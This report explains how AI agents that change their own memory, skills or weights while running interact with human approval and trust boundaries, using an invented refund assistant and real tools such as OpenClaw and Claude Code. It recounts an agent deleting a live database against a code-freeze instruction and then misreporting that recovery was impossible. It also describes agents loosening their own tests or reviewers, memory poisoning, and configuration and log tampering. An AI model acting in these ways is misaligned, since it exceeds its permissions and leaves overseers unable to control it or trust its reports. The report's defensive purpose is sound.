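# Human approval and trust boundaries for AI systems that change their own behaviour while running

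## How software changes under review, and how it changes itself while running

For most software, a programmer writes a new version, and colleagues and automatic tests check it before it replaces the version in use. AI programs now do much of the writing, but the order can stay the same. In a reviewed coding environment, an AI proposes code and a person or an automatic check examines it before it goes into use. Some newer AI systems instead alter their own notes, tools, program code or even trained parameters while running, and the altered version handles the next piece of work. This is called runtime self-modification, which means a change that a system makes, while running, to anything that shapes its own later behaviour.

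An approval is a decision by an authorised person, or by a check standing in for one, that a stated action or change may go ahead. Approval of ordinary software covers a particular version, which stays the same until somebody releases another. If the system modifies itself, the version a manager approved on Monday may no longer exist on Friday, even though nobody has released a new one.

### The parts of an agent

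An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle refunds. The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model's replies depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed before the shop used it. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model the shop's instructions and the customer's message, reads the reply and carries out any action the reply specifies. These actions use tools, which are functions that the harness makes available to the model. The refund assistant has one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds, up to a total of $1,000 a day.

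The assistant also keeps a memory and a set of skills. Its memory is a file of notes, such as "this carrier's tracking page runs a day behind". The harness copies these notes into the model's input in later conversations, because the model by itself retains nothing between them. Its skills are saved routines, some in plain instructions and some in code. The assistant writes a skill after working out how to do something and reuses it in similar cases.

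The agent consists of the model and its harness. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define it the same way, because someone who looked only at the model would miss changes in the machinery that selects and carries out actions.

The shop is invented, but its weakness has a precedent in research. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory comes to link refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds to people who have not asked for one. This can happen through ordinary work and feedback, without an attacker.

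### One change under review

Suppose the shop refunds postage when a parcel arrives more than five days late, and the assistant currently takes the customer's word for the delivery date. An employee wants it to check the carrier's tracking record instead. If the shop keeps its code on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing software, she can give the request to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding agent. Copilot writes the change on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the main copy. The pull request's page shows the change line by line, in a view called the diff. Nobody has checked the change yet, but this does no harm because customers are still talking to the old version.

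When Copilot proposes a change, the automatic workflows that usually run a project's tests wait by default until a person has looked at the change and pressed a button, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. A workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets, so merely running an unread change could do damage. GitHub asks reviewers to be especially alert to edits in the folder that defines the workflows, where a change could rewrite the procedure that is about to test it. Since March 2026, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced, a repository's administrators may switch off this wait and accept the risk in exchange for quicker feedback.

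Tests check only the cases somebody thought to include. For instance, a lost parcel has no delivery date, but neither does one that left the warehouse an hour ago. If Copilot's code treats an empty date as a late one, the assistant will refund postage on parcels that have only just left. A test with an empty date would catch this error. Without that test, someone reading the code has to notice it.

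The reviewer reads the diff and judges whether the change does what was requested and nothing else. If a repository requires approvals, approval from the employee who gave Copilot the task does not count towards the required number, so a second person has to review the change. That person can ask Copilot for corrections or make them directly on the branch.

Since September 2026, the reviewer can be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that makes an AI reviewer's approval count like a colleague's. It is off unless an administrator turns it on, and administrators can limit it to certain files. The shop could let the AI reviewer approve changes to the wording of its emails but require a person to approve changes to the payment code. Whether the reviewer is a person or an AI, an approval covers only the exact text reviewed. If anyone pushes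 further edits to the branch, GitHub dismisses the approval and someone must request a new one.

After approval, somebody merges the change into the main copy of the code, and a release puts that copy on the shop's servers. Until then the old version answers every customer message, so an error found at an earlier step doesn't affect customers and takes up only some of the shop's working time. The shop keeps the old version after the release and can put it back if refunds jump the next morning.

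### The same change in a system that edits itself

The assistant can also make the change on its own. Suppose a customer complains about a late parcel and the order system shows no delivery date. The assistant works out how to get the date from the carrier's tracking page, writes a short routine that does the same lookup, and saves it among its skills. It then uses the routine for the next customer with a late parcel.

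Nobody requested this change, and the only way to see a diff is to compare the skills folder before and after. The only test was the case at hand, a parcel that had a delivery date, so the error with empty dates goes unnoticed. Saving the file takes the place of merging and releasing. Review comes last, when an accountant wonders about the postage refunds. The daily limit still holds because the payment tool enforces it and the new routine cannot change it, but the shop may lose up to $1,000 a day until somebody looks into the refunds.

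Products of this kind are already available. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates skills from experience, improves them during use and keeps what it has learned across sessions. Its documentation, *Skills System*, mentions an approval gate for writing skills, which applies if the user has it switched on. Users who want this check must therefore make sure it is on, whereas GitHub's defaults require action from those who want less checking.

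*I Built a Server That Rewrites Itself While Running*, a first-hand account published by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, shows the basic mechanism in a very small system. It describes a web server of about 700 lines, built in an hour. Visitors propose features and vote on them. Every sixty seconds, one AI agent picks the request with the most votes and passes it to another, which asks the language model Claude to write the feature as a single JavaScript file. If the file passes a validator's checks, the server discards its stored copy of any earlier version, loads the new file and serves the feature without a restart. The feature appears in every visitor's browser about four seconds after the file passes.

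The validator first checks that the file is syntactically valid JavaScript, and about one in eight of the generated files failed this check. It then searches the text for a list of dangerous functions, such as those that open a command shell, write to the disk, connect to other machines or read stored credentials. The builder concedes that a clever enough request could get past this search. There is no test suite or code review, and the only way to undo a change is to delete the file. One feature can also overwrite another's web addresses.

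The design also gives each generated file a handle to a database, and the published list of forbidden functions does not prevent the file from changing the data stored there. If this database holds the votes, as seems likely in a program this small, a badly written feature could alter the ranking that decides which feature comes next. The account is good evidence that the mechanics of self-modification are easy, but it describes a demonstration for around twenty simultaneous users, and its builder does not recommend the method for real software.

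A third arrangement, between these two, keeps every step of the review but has no person carry them out. *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026), a programmer's report, describes an agent called Loom that edited its own source code inside an isolated container. A second agent outside the container fetched the edit, ran 236 tests, had a language model review the diff and then promoted the change to the main copy. Promotion makes a proposed change part of the live system. The whole run took 56 seconds, and no human touched a file.

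The small edit made two private functions public and added tests for them. It came after sixteen failed attempts, some caused by faults in the pipeline and one by an exhausted budget. In one case the AI reviewer rejected a valid change that had passed all its tests, because of clutter in the diff. The programmer then rewrote the reviewer's instructions, so a person still decided what the reviewer should overlook, even though no person took part in the sequence of steps.

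### Self-changing programs before language models

Programs that change themselves are much older than language models. The SSEC, a machine IBM demonstrated in January 1948, could alter its own instructions, and programmers of early computers used the technique to save scarce memory. The Linux kernel still rewrites parts of its own code in memory at start-up to suit the processor it is running on.

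Other systems let people change a program without stopping it. Users of Smalltalk, a programming language and working environment from the research centre Xerox PARC, could edit the system while they used it. In *Introducing the Smalltalk Zoo*, Hsu (2020) recounts PARC's 1979 demonstration to Steve Jobs of Apple. Dan Ingalls, Smalltalk's lead programmer, changed how selected text looked by editing a few lines while the system ran. When Jobs disliked the jerky scrolling, Ingalls reorganised some code over lunch and then made the scrolling smooth with one simple change. Most systems of the time had to be recompiled and reloaded for such a change. Hsu judges that this openness was given up in later personal computers in favour of security and consistency.

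Lisp, an older language, offered something similar through a prompt where a programmer can inspect a running program and type new instructions into it. In May 1999 engineers from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory let a program called Remote Agent operate the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported the experiment as a success, though a timing fault appeared during the flight. *Very Remote Debugging* quotes one of the programmers, who found the live Lisp prompt aboard the spacecraft invaluable for tracking down the fault from 100 million miles away. Ground tests and a thorough review before launch had missed the fault, which is a strong argument for being able to inspect and change a running system.

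The Erlang language lets programs load new code without stopping, and has careful rules for replacing the old code. Erlang/OTP's *Compilation and Code Loading* explains that two versions of a module, the current one and the old one, can run side by side. A process already running the old version can continue in it until it makes a call that moves it to the current one. If someone loads a third version, the system removes the oldest and ends any process still running it. A module can also include a start-up function that must return "ok" before the new version takes over. If the function fails, the previous version stays in use. Before release 19, such a failure could leave the system with no working version of the module.

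Research on self-adaptive systems removed the person from routine changes. These systems are programs that adjust themselves to conditions their designers could not determine beforehand. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A managed system does the work, while a managing system runs a loop in which it monitors the managed system, analyses whether the goals are being met, plans an adaptation and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. A website that adds servers when traffic rises is one example.

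Language models make a much larger range of changes possible. Ingalls wrote the new code himself when he edited Smalltalk, and the Linux kernel patches itself with alternatives that programmers wrote beforehand. A language model can compose a change that no programmer wrote or foresaw. The research prospects in Li and colleagues' survey included planning from documents in ordinary language, learning from failed attempts, and summarising successful ones as skills for later use. Hermes Agent now includes the last of these as a standard feature. No one can list in advance all the routines the refund assistant might write, so no one can test them all before it runs. Ordinary text can also change how the program behaves. The assistant can turn a remark in one customer's email into a note that governs how it treats the next customer.

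### Three dimensions of self-modification

The term "self-modifying" thus covers everything from a kernel that patches itself once at start-up to an agent that rewrites its own source code. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sorts this range along three dimensions it calls persistence, mutable scope and loop closure.

Persistence is how long a change keeps its influence, whether for one episode, into later sessions, or into later versions of the system. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and retains nothing, while the other stores it as a skill, scores well with it and uses it again. A model trained on the second agent's work may then learn it too.

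Mutable scope is what the system may change. It ranges from outputs, at the narrow end, to memory, skills and tools, then the model's weights, and finally the evaluators and procedures that govern later changes. The refund assistant has a fairly wide scope if it can write code, and a wider one if it can edit the instruction that determines which notes are worth keeping. A mistake in that instruction affects every later note, not just the cases that a single bad note would touch.

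Loop closure is how much of the process runs without outside intervention, from setting the task through gathering feedback to proposing, selecting and committing a change. CircleCI's server handles every step from writing the code to releasing it, but visitors still supply the ideas and the votes. Loom went further on scope because it edited a file in its own self-modification code, though a person had chosen the task for its safety. Smalltalk allowed changes to almost anything but automated no part of the loop. Gong and colleagues stress that the dimensions need not increase together and do not measure intelligence.

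They use these dimensions to distinguish three forms of improvement. Local improvement changes behaviour only within one episode. Persistent system adaptation carries changes into later interactions, and many current agents do this. Recursive development changes the procedures that produce, judge or accept future changes. A good benchmark score does not show which form a system has reached. An agent that rewrites its own orchestration code qualifies as recursive development only if the rewriting affects how it makes and accepts later changes.

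Gong and colleagues also write a single round of self-modification in symbols. Let $S_t$ be the lasting state of the system at round $t$:

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the computing equipment and basic software, $A_t$ is everything the agent has stored (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and $\theta_t$ is the model's weights. Let $X_t$ be the experience available in that round. An updater $U_t$ generates candidate changes, an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice among them, and the system commits the one selected. In slightly simplified notation, the round begins when the updater draws a set of candidates $C_t$ from a distribution $Q$ that depends on the present state and on recent experience:

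$$C_t \sim Q_{U_t}(S_t, X_t)$$

The selection step picks one change, $d_t$, from this set:

$$d_t \sim \mathrm{Select}(C_t)$$

A function $F$ then applies that change to the old state and gives the new one:

$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, d_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw, so the same week of experience could lead to different changes.

For the refund assistant, $X_t$ might be a week of conversations with the customers' ratings attached. The updater produces two candidates from these: the routine that looks up delivery dates, and a note that customers give better ratings after a refund. If the evaluator chooses by ratings, it may well select the note. The assistant commits it, and the following week's conversations begin from a state that favours refunds. Shao and colleagues describe this pattern, and the equations allow it because they do not require a committed change to make the system more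 capable or safer.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, but its selection step allows for no change and uses an authorization condition as well as an estimate of usefulness. A change can be useful without anyone having permitted it. For example, the note about ratings is accurate and may help the shop understand its customers, but nobody at the shop has decided that the assistant should act on it by offering refunds unprompted. In the final step, the system can also revise the selected change, ignore it or quarantine it, so selection does not automatically lead to use.

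### Where the definition is hard to apply

Runtime self-modification has a simple definition that gives less simple results at the edges. Five changes to the refund assistant test it.

| Change | How long it lasts | What it alters | Runtime self-modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script run once and discarded | One conversation | Nothing that remains | No |
| A saved note | Until deletion | Memory | Yes, if the note can reach the model again |
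| A new skill | Until deletion | Skills | Yes |
| A switch of model provider | Until the next switch | The model | Yes, if the agent or its harness makes the switch |
| Retrained weights | Until replacement | The model | Yes, if the agent starts the training and loads the result |

The discarded script can still do harm, even though it falls outside the definition. If it adds up a customer's returns incorrectly, it can immediately pay out too much money. But the script is an action, so a check on actions can deal with it. Chen and colleagues likewise leave one-off outputs, and tool use whose results are not carried forward, outside the core of their survey. What the script leaves in place matters more than how briefly it runs, so the case changes if it leaves, say, a file of customer totals that the harness reads the next day.

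A saved note, the mildest-looking of the five, can count as self-modification even though no code is rewritten. Chen and colleagues follow one instruction, to choose the fastest option for a certain user even at a higher price, as it moves between places with its wording unchanged. On a web page it is an unverified claim. In long-term memory it is a preference, as part of a workflow it can steer many later tasks, and in a template for tool calls it can affect purchases. For both notes and code, Zhang and Zhang test whether the changed part can influence a protected action under the authority the agent currently holds, rather than whether any bytes have changed. By this test, a note that the harness never shows to the model again is only a record.

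A new skill is the clearest case of software changing itself while running, since the agent saves a procedure for reuse. The remaining doubt is about how far the change reaches. A skill for looking up delivery dates changes how the agent does its work, while a skill for writing and checking other skills affects how the agent makes later changes to itself, which comes close to recursive development.

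The model provider can change without anyone editing a note, a skill or the shop's code. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes an agent that lets its user switch models and providers in the middle of a task. If an employee at the shop makes the switch, it is an ordinary change by a person, which the shop can review like any other. If the harness switches automatically because the usual provider is down or has become expensive, the system has replaced the part that interprets the refund rules, and the definition applies. Zhang and Zhang list a switch of model or provider, along with updates to memory and skills, as a change to whatever selects the agent's actions.

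A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. The assistant has not modified itself, because the change came from outside, but its behaviour may still shift, and a check that covers only the shop's own files will not detect the change.

Retraining a model's weights can be a reviewed change or runtime self-modification, depending on who runs the process. If the shop's engineers train a new model on last year's conversations, test it and release it, that is a reviewed change to an unusual kind of file. If the agent collects its own conversations, starts the training and loads the result while customers are writing in, that is runtime self-modification, even though both procedures could produce the same weights. Retrained weights are also harder to review than a skill, because a skill is text that someone can read, while a diff between two sets of weights is a list of billions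 of changed numbers.

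## What a trust boundary is, and how self-modification moves it

The refund assistant can rewrite its notes and skills, but the payment tool still rejects any request that would take the day's refunds over $1,000, whatever reason the assistant gives. This kind of fixed limit is called an effect ceiling. It holds because of a trust boundary, the line the shop has drawn between the payment tool, whose answer it accepts, and the assistant, whose requests the tool must check.

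In security engineering, the trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. For the daily limit, it consists of the payment tool's code, the stored figure of $1,000, the running total, and the computer and operating system underneath them. The language model, the notes and the skills are outside the base. A component is outside if the rule would hold even when that component behaved as badly as possible. For example, if the model requested refunds all day, the payment tool would still stop at $1,000.

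Here, a component is "trusted" if a rule depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. The shop's five-day rule for postage refunds is only a sentence in the assistant's instructions, and no tool enforces it. The trusted computing base for this rule therefore includes the model, the notes and every skill that handles delivery dates, which together make up most of what the assistant can change. This puts the assistant inside the trust boundary for the refund rule, even though it is outside the boundary for another rule.

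### The reference monitor

The classic account of how to guard such a boundary is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study panel assumed that one of those people was hostile, had a legitimate account and could write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel pictured the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. The refund assistant's row would have "read" under the order records, "request" under refunds and an empty cell under the daily limit.

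Anderson required the checking mechanism to run every time, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the rule that checks must run every time its usual name, complete mediation. Under this rule, the system checks authority at every access to every object. Suppose the shop gives the assistant another tool, which issues store credit and writes directly to customers' accounts. The limit on refunds still works, but the assistant can now issue any amount of credit. Anderson concluded from such cases that any program the checks skip is part of the security apparatus, so it must be as tamper-proof and as thoroughly verified as the checking mechanism. The credit tool is now part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody at the shop thinks of it as a security component.

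Both the payment tool's code and the data it relies on must be protected from tampering. An assistant that could edit the file containing the $1,000 limit could raise it, and one that could reset the running total to zero could keep spending past it, all without changing the tool's code.

A tool that adds and compares might need only thirty lines, few enough for a programmer to read them all and test every kind of case. The shop might prefer a second language model that judges whether each refund is reasonable. This would catch mistakes that the limit misses, such as a postage refund for a parcel that came on time, but nobody can test a model on every message a customer might write. By Anderson's standard, the second model is useful alongside the limit but shouldn't replace it.

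Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system was itself too large to verify as the checking mechanism, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it. Anderson put little weight on failed break-in attempts, because not finding a flaw doesn't show that a system is secure.

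Even a perfect reference monitor checks only whether a request is authorised. If the assistant requests forty $20 refunds for customers who never asked for one, the payment tool will pay them because they are all within the assistant's authority.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares current agents with operating systems and treats the language model as an untrusted user. An operating system's kernel enforces rules from a level that the user's programs cannot reach. Many of these agents have no equivalent mechanism. Their model, tools, memory and file access all share one level of trust, and some of their safety rules are sentences that the model reads, which later text can override.

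*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes how an AI agent erased live company data in July 2025. SaaStr was using the agent to build software on the Replit platform and had repeatedly told it to freeze the code. The agent still ran a command that deleted records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's credentials worked on the live database as well as the test one. A check in code at the database would have rejected the command however the model interpreted its instructions.

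### How a customer's remark becomes a standing instruction

A boundary can also move while every component works as designed. Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "You always refund postage when the box arrives dented." The shop has no such policy, and the customer is honestly mistaken.

1. The harness copies the email into the model's input. At this point the remark is unverified outside content, a claim that the assistant should consider and need not obey.
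2. The harness later has the model summarise the conversation for its memory, and the summary includes "postage refunded for dented boxes". The remark is now the agent's own record. The customer has dropped out of the sentence, so nothing marks it as a claim.
3. A scheduled job tidies the memory. The model finds the note, and beside it a good rating from a customer who received such a refund, and writes "Refund postage when the box arrives dented" into the instructions. The remark is now a standing instruction, equal in rank to the rules the shop wrote.
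4. Another customer mentions a dent. The assistant follows its instructions and requests a refund, which now carries the shop's own authority. The payment tool receives a request from a permitted caller for an amount under the limit, and pays.

A customer has set the shop's refund policy, though nobody at the shop decided that customers could. No single step looks like a security decision, because the shop wants its assistant to summarise, tidy and follow instructions.

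Pirch and colleagues identify summarising as a sensitive step because it can make a tool's error or an attacker's text permanent. Gong and colleagues say the critical transition happens when material the agent has merely encountered becomes a lasting influence that remains after the source is gone. They add that an agent may summarise a successful strategy and leave out the conditions that made it safe. For example, the shop might once have refunded postage on a dented box because the goods inside were broken, and the summary could easily omit the broken goods.

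The payment tool cannot catch the error at the end because it can check who made the request but not where the reason for it came from. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described a similar gap in the operating systems of the time. Their service functions usually had no way to identify their callers, so they could not check whether a request was valid.

The model also cannot reliably keep instructions and information apart, because both reach it as text in one stream. Pirch and colleagues compare this with ordinary computers, which can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so the harness has to label the text. It could record that a note came from a customer's email and refuse to copy it into the instructions until an employee agrees. Gong and colleagues mention a similar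 research system, MemTX, which records where each memory entry came from and separates writing an entry from accepting it as a belief.

The most dangerous notes of this kind are about permission, such as "the manager has approved refunds for dented boxes". Gong and colleagues cite a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. A monitor should therefore look up approvals in a record that the agent cannot write to, and never rely on the agent's memory of them.

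### Where OpenClaw keeps its rules and memory

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat applications. It appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, it keeps most of what shapes its behaviour in a folder of ordinary text files. The assistant's file tools work in this folder.

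| Place | What it holds | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` | Operating instructions, read at the start of every session | The user, and the agent when it learns a lesson |
| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries, read every session | The user, and the agent through its file tools |
| `USER.md` | The user's preferences, read every session | The user and the agent |
| `MEMORY.md` | Lasting facts and decisions, read only in private sessions | The agent, freely, in those sessions |
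| Daily notes | A log for each day | The agent |
| Learned skills | Procedures the agent wrote for itself | The agent, with or without approval depending on the version |
| Configuration and credentials | Settings, permissions and access to accounts, kept outside the folder | The operator, and the agent for some settings |

A remark can become an instruction through these files. Every few days, a scheduled job has OpenClaw's agents review their recent daily notes and record lessons in `AGENTS.md` or in a skill. The default `AGENTS.md` also contains a list headed "Red Lines", which begins with a rule against leaking private data. So OpenClaw instructs the agent to update the file that contains its safety rules.

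The stronger boundary is between the Gateway, which is the program that holds the credentials, the configuration and the policy on what the agent may run, and the place where commands run. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* shows the Gateway as the trusted part, with commands running in a separate, isolated place. By default, however, that isolation is off, and commands run on the Gateway's own machine without anyone's approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* counts anyone who can modify the configuration as a trusted operator, but also advises users to assume that outsiders can manipulate the model. These positions are hard to reconcile on default settings. If the agent's commands run under an account that can write the configuration, the agent has a trusted operator's power even though outsiders may be able to manipulate its model.

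OpenClaw openly describes the default as meant for a personal assistant with one trusted operator. A shop that lets strangers write to its assistant falls outside that use. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents on their recommended settings, counting an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three tries. They could change the configuration of two agents, OpenClaw and the security-focused IronClaw. The attempt failed on NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a container and fixes the configuration in the container's image, so the agent cannot reconfigure itself.

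### When the agent can change its own checks

A bad skill for dented boxes leads to bad refunds for those boxes. If the assistant can also rewrite the procedure that admits new skills, one bad edit can let in any number of bad skills. Gong and colleagues add that the safety tests may then stop being informative, because they were designed for the kind of change that the old procedure produced.

Permission settings are the most obvious example. OpenClaw gives its agents a tool for changing some of the Gateway's settings, with a guard that blocks changes to sensitive ones. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how the developers kept the list of protected settings by hand and did not keep it up to date as the software gained new ones. This moved the trust boundary, because a manipulated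 model could then make lasting changes to settings that affected, among other things, how commands run and where credentials go. Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also recommends basing access on permission rather than exclusion. If the guard used a list of settings that the model may change, every new setting would stay protected until somebody added it.

Tests and review rules can also weaken more slowly. If the assistant is allowed to edit the tests for its skills, the quickest way to get a failing skill accepted is to relax its test, and a system that searches for accepted changes will tend to discover this. The same problem arises if the assistant can choose the model that reviews its work. If it tries several reviewers and keeps the one that causes the fewest delays, it may end up with the most lenient one without intending to weaken the review.

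People use logs to find out that a check has failed, though logs do not block anything. Pirch and colleagues could tamper with the log files of three of the four agents. Without a protected log, people have to rely on the agent's own account, which can be wrong. In the Replit case, the agent reported that nobody could restore the deleted data, but restoring it worked.

### Who proposes, who evaluates and who commits

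If the assistant treats good ratings as the goal, it will write the note about refunds and ratings and also judge the note an improvement. Asking it to check its work applies the same mistaken goal again. An evaluator with a different standard, such as whether the shop's policy allows the refund, might catch the mistake.

Gong and colleagues offer a way to measure whether an evaluator is making matters worse. Number the candidate changes $k = 1, 2, \ldots$ and let $r_k$ be the risk that candidate $k$ would bring, as measured by a fixed outside test. Let $q_k$ be its share among the proposals and $p_k$ its share after selection. The shift in risk due to selection is

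$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

In their example, two equally weighted candidates have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. An evaluator that always picks the second shifts the rate by +0.10 from that average. Calculating this shift requires the rejected candidates as well as the accepted ones, and an outside test that the system has not adapted to. If an assistant runs its own selection and discards the candidates it rejects, the shift cannot be calculated.

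A separate party also needs to commit the change, for different reasons. An evaluation gives evidence that a change works, but somebody still has to decide whether the organisation wants it. And if the proposer can write directly to the live system, it can skip the evaluation, so the system already fails Anderson's requirement that the check run every time.

OpenClaw built this separation into Skill Workshop, the part of the program that manages skills the agent writes. When OpenClaw announced Skill Workshop in June 2026, each new skill began as a pending proposal. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* describes storing each proposal in its own file and changing the live skills only through an "apply" step. A proposed update includes a fingerprint of the version it would replace, and it lapses if that version changes first. OpenClaw stores each evaluation with the exact revision it concerns,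 in a record that can be added to but not edited. Only a completed verdict of "block" stops a proposal, so a proposal still gets through if its evaluator crashes.

In OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent by default had to go through an approval prompt before applying its own proposal. By October the defaults had changed. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, reports that version 2026.10.4 let the agent apply proposals without asking unless the user chose otherwise, and that version 2026.10.10 removed the review-first arrangement. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* also describes what appears to be the later design, which applies every change immediately, saves the previous version and offers an undo. The user can then reverse a change instead of approving it beforehand. Undo works well when somebody notices a clumsy skill, but it does not recover refunds the skill has already paid.

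Gong and colleagues recommend four controls, which apply from before a change exists until after it has gone wrong. Modification boundaries set which components the system may change, who may widen that range, and which information may influence a change. The shop could let the assistant write skills but not tests, and keep customers' emails out of the instructions. Checks before commitment keep a proposed change out of the live system while someone tests it with the components that depend on it, because a skill that is safe alone may be unsafe in combination.

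Independent authorisation means that whatever proposes a change cannot also approve it. Gong and colleagues warn that a second model does not guarantee independence, because two evaluators may miss the same problems. Approval for a change to the evaluator or the update procedure has to come from an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. Lineage and recovery link each accepted change to its source, its test results, its approver and everything built on it. If the shop deletes the rule about dented boxes, it also has to find the email template and the skill that the assistant derived from the rule, and check whether the rule reappears in later summaries.

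The four controls are recommendations drawn from a survey of research, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that how well the controls work depends on the threat and on whether someone can enforce the boundaries. They also suggest matching the effort to the change, so a note about one carrier's tracking page needs far less effort than an edit to the review rules.

### Can an agent repair controls it may not touch?

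Controls have faults, as OpenClaw's outdated list of settings shows, and an agent may be the first to run into them. Agents are also good at repairs. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several such agents, describes agents that install the tools they need and fix the bugs they encounter. Suppose the shop's payment tool wrongly counts cancelled refunds towards the daily limit. By noon it rejects everything, and an assistant that could fix the fault by correcting one line has to leave customers waiting.

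The assistant can still diagnose the fault, write the correction and add a test that demonstrates it, but it cannot put the correction into use. The UT Austin slides recommend that a blocked action return the reason, the state of the system and a proposed next step, without carrying out that step. An engineer may need five minutes to review this information. The drawback of the restriction is the wait for the engineer, which is short on a weekday and long on a holiday weekend.

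In return, the shop gets protection against a bias in which faults the assistant notices. The assistant will quickly find a control that is too strict, because it interrupts its work, but while handling refunds it has little occasion to discover one that is too loose. If it repaired its own controls, most of its repairs would therefore loosen them, even if it made each one in good faith. Some repairs would also be mistaken, because wrong and correct refusals look much the same to the assistant.

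The objection still holds when waiting does damage, for example if the payment tool starts, at night, to pay every refund twice. The shop can prepare for this by letting the assistant suspend refunds without approval, while leaving the decision to resume them to a person. Suspension can also do harm, because a customer who learned how to trigger it could stop everyone else's refunds, so it should either expire or set off an alert that wakes someone.

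## How well approval works in reviewed coding environments

The refund assistant may propose a repair to the payment tool, but an engineer must decide whether to approve it. This protects the shop only if she reads the proposal carefully. The best evidence on whether people read proposals carefully comes from programming, where they now receive approval requests from AI agents many times a day.

### The parts of an approval

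An approval has five parts: who decides, on what object, with what information, for how long, and whether anyone can withdraw it. All five vary within Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second language model called the classifier decides in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this mode in March as a research preview. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set another default, so for many programmers the usual approver is already a program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable check called Auto-review.

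The object can be a single action, a plan, a diff or a standing rule, and the other parts change with it.

| Object | What the approver sees | How long the approval lasts | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a command | The text of the command | One action | Impossible once the command has run |
| A plan | A description of the intended changes | While the agent carries out the plan | Stop the agent or send it back to planning |
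| A diff | The changed lines, usually with test results | While the text stays the same | Dismiss the approval before the merge, or reverse the change later |
| A standing rule | A pattern that later commands may match | Often until somebody deletes the rule | Delete the rule, which affects only later commands |

The person who approves a standing rule doesn't see the commands it will cover. For instance, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` also allows the system to run programs that nobody has written yet.

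An approver who sees the full text of a command may still not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command for clearing out old build files and then rebuilding the program. Each project defines which files the command clears out. In one project it removes only files that the rebuild will recreate, while in another the same command deletes the source code and its history.

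In Claude Code, a user's approval can cover one command or, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, every later use of that command in the same project. A limit stated in conversation is easier to lose than an approval. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload code, but it finds this limit by rereading the conversation before each check, and the sentence may disappear when the program condenses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program keeps in its settings.

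### Reviewing code and approving actions

A code reviewer examines a finished change and can wait a day, rerun the tests or ask a colleague before anything reaches customers. Someone who approves an action has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of a task, and the command's effects may never appear in the code. An agent could write a faultless feature and delete a table from a live database along the way, and the diff would show only the feature. The Replit agent's deletion of SaaStr's records was such an action, so even a perfect review of its code would not have prevented it.

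In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful code review therefore does little to predict how developers treat an agent's actions.

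Of the seven kinds of action the survey asked about, developers were most careful about access to secrets and other sensitive files, yet 21% often let an agent read these without a close look. The figure was 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review their requests less closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most of the others probably could not reconstruct later what they had approved.

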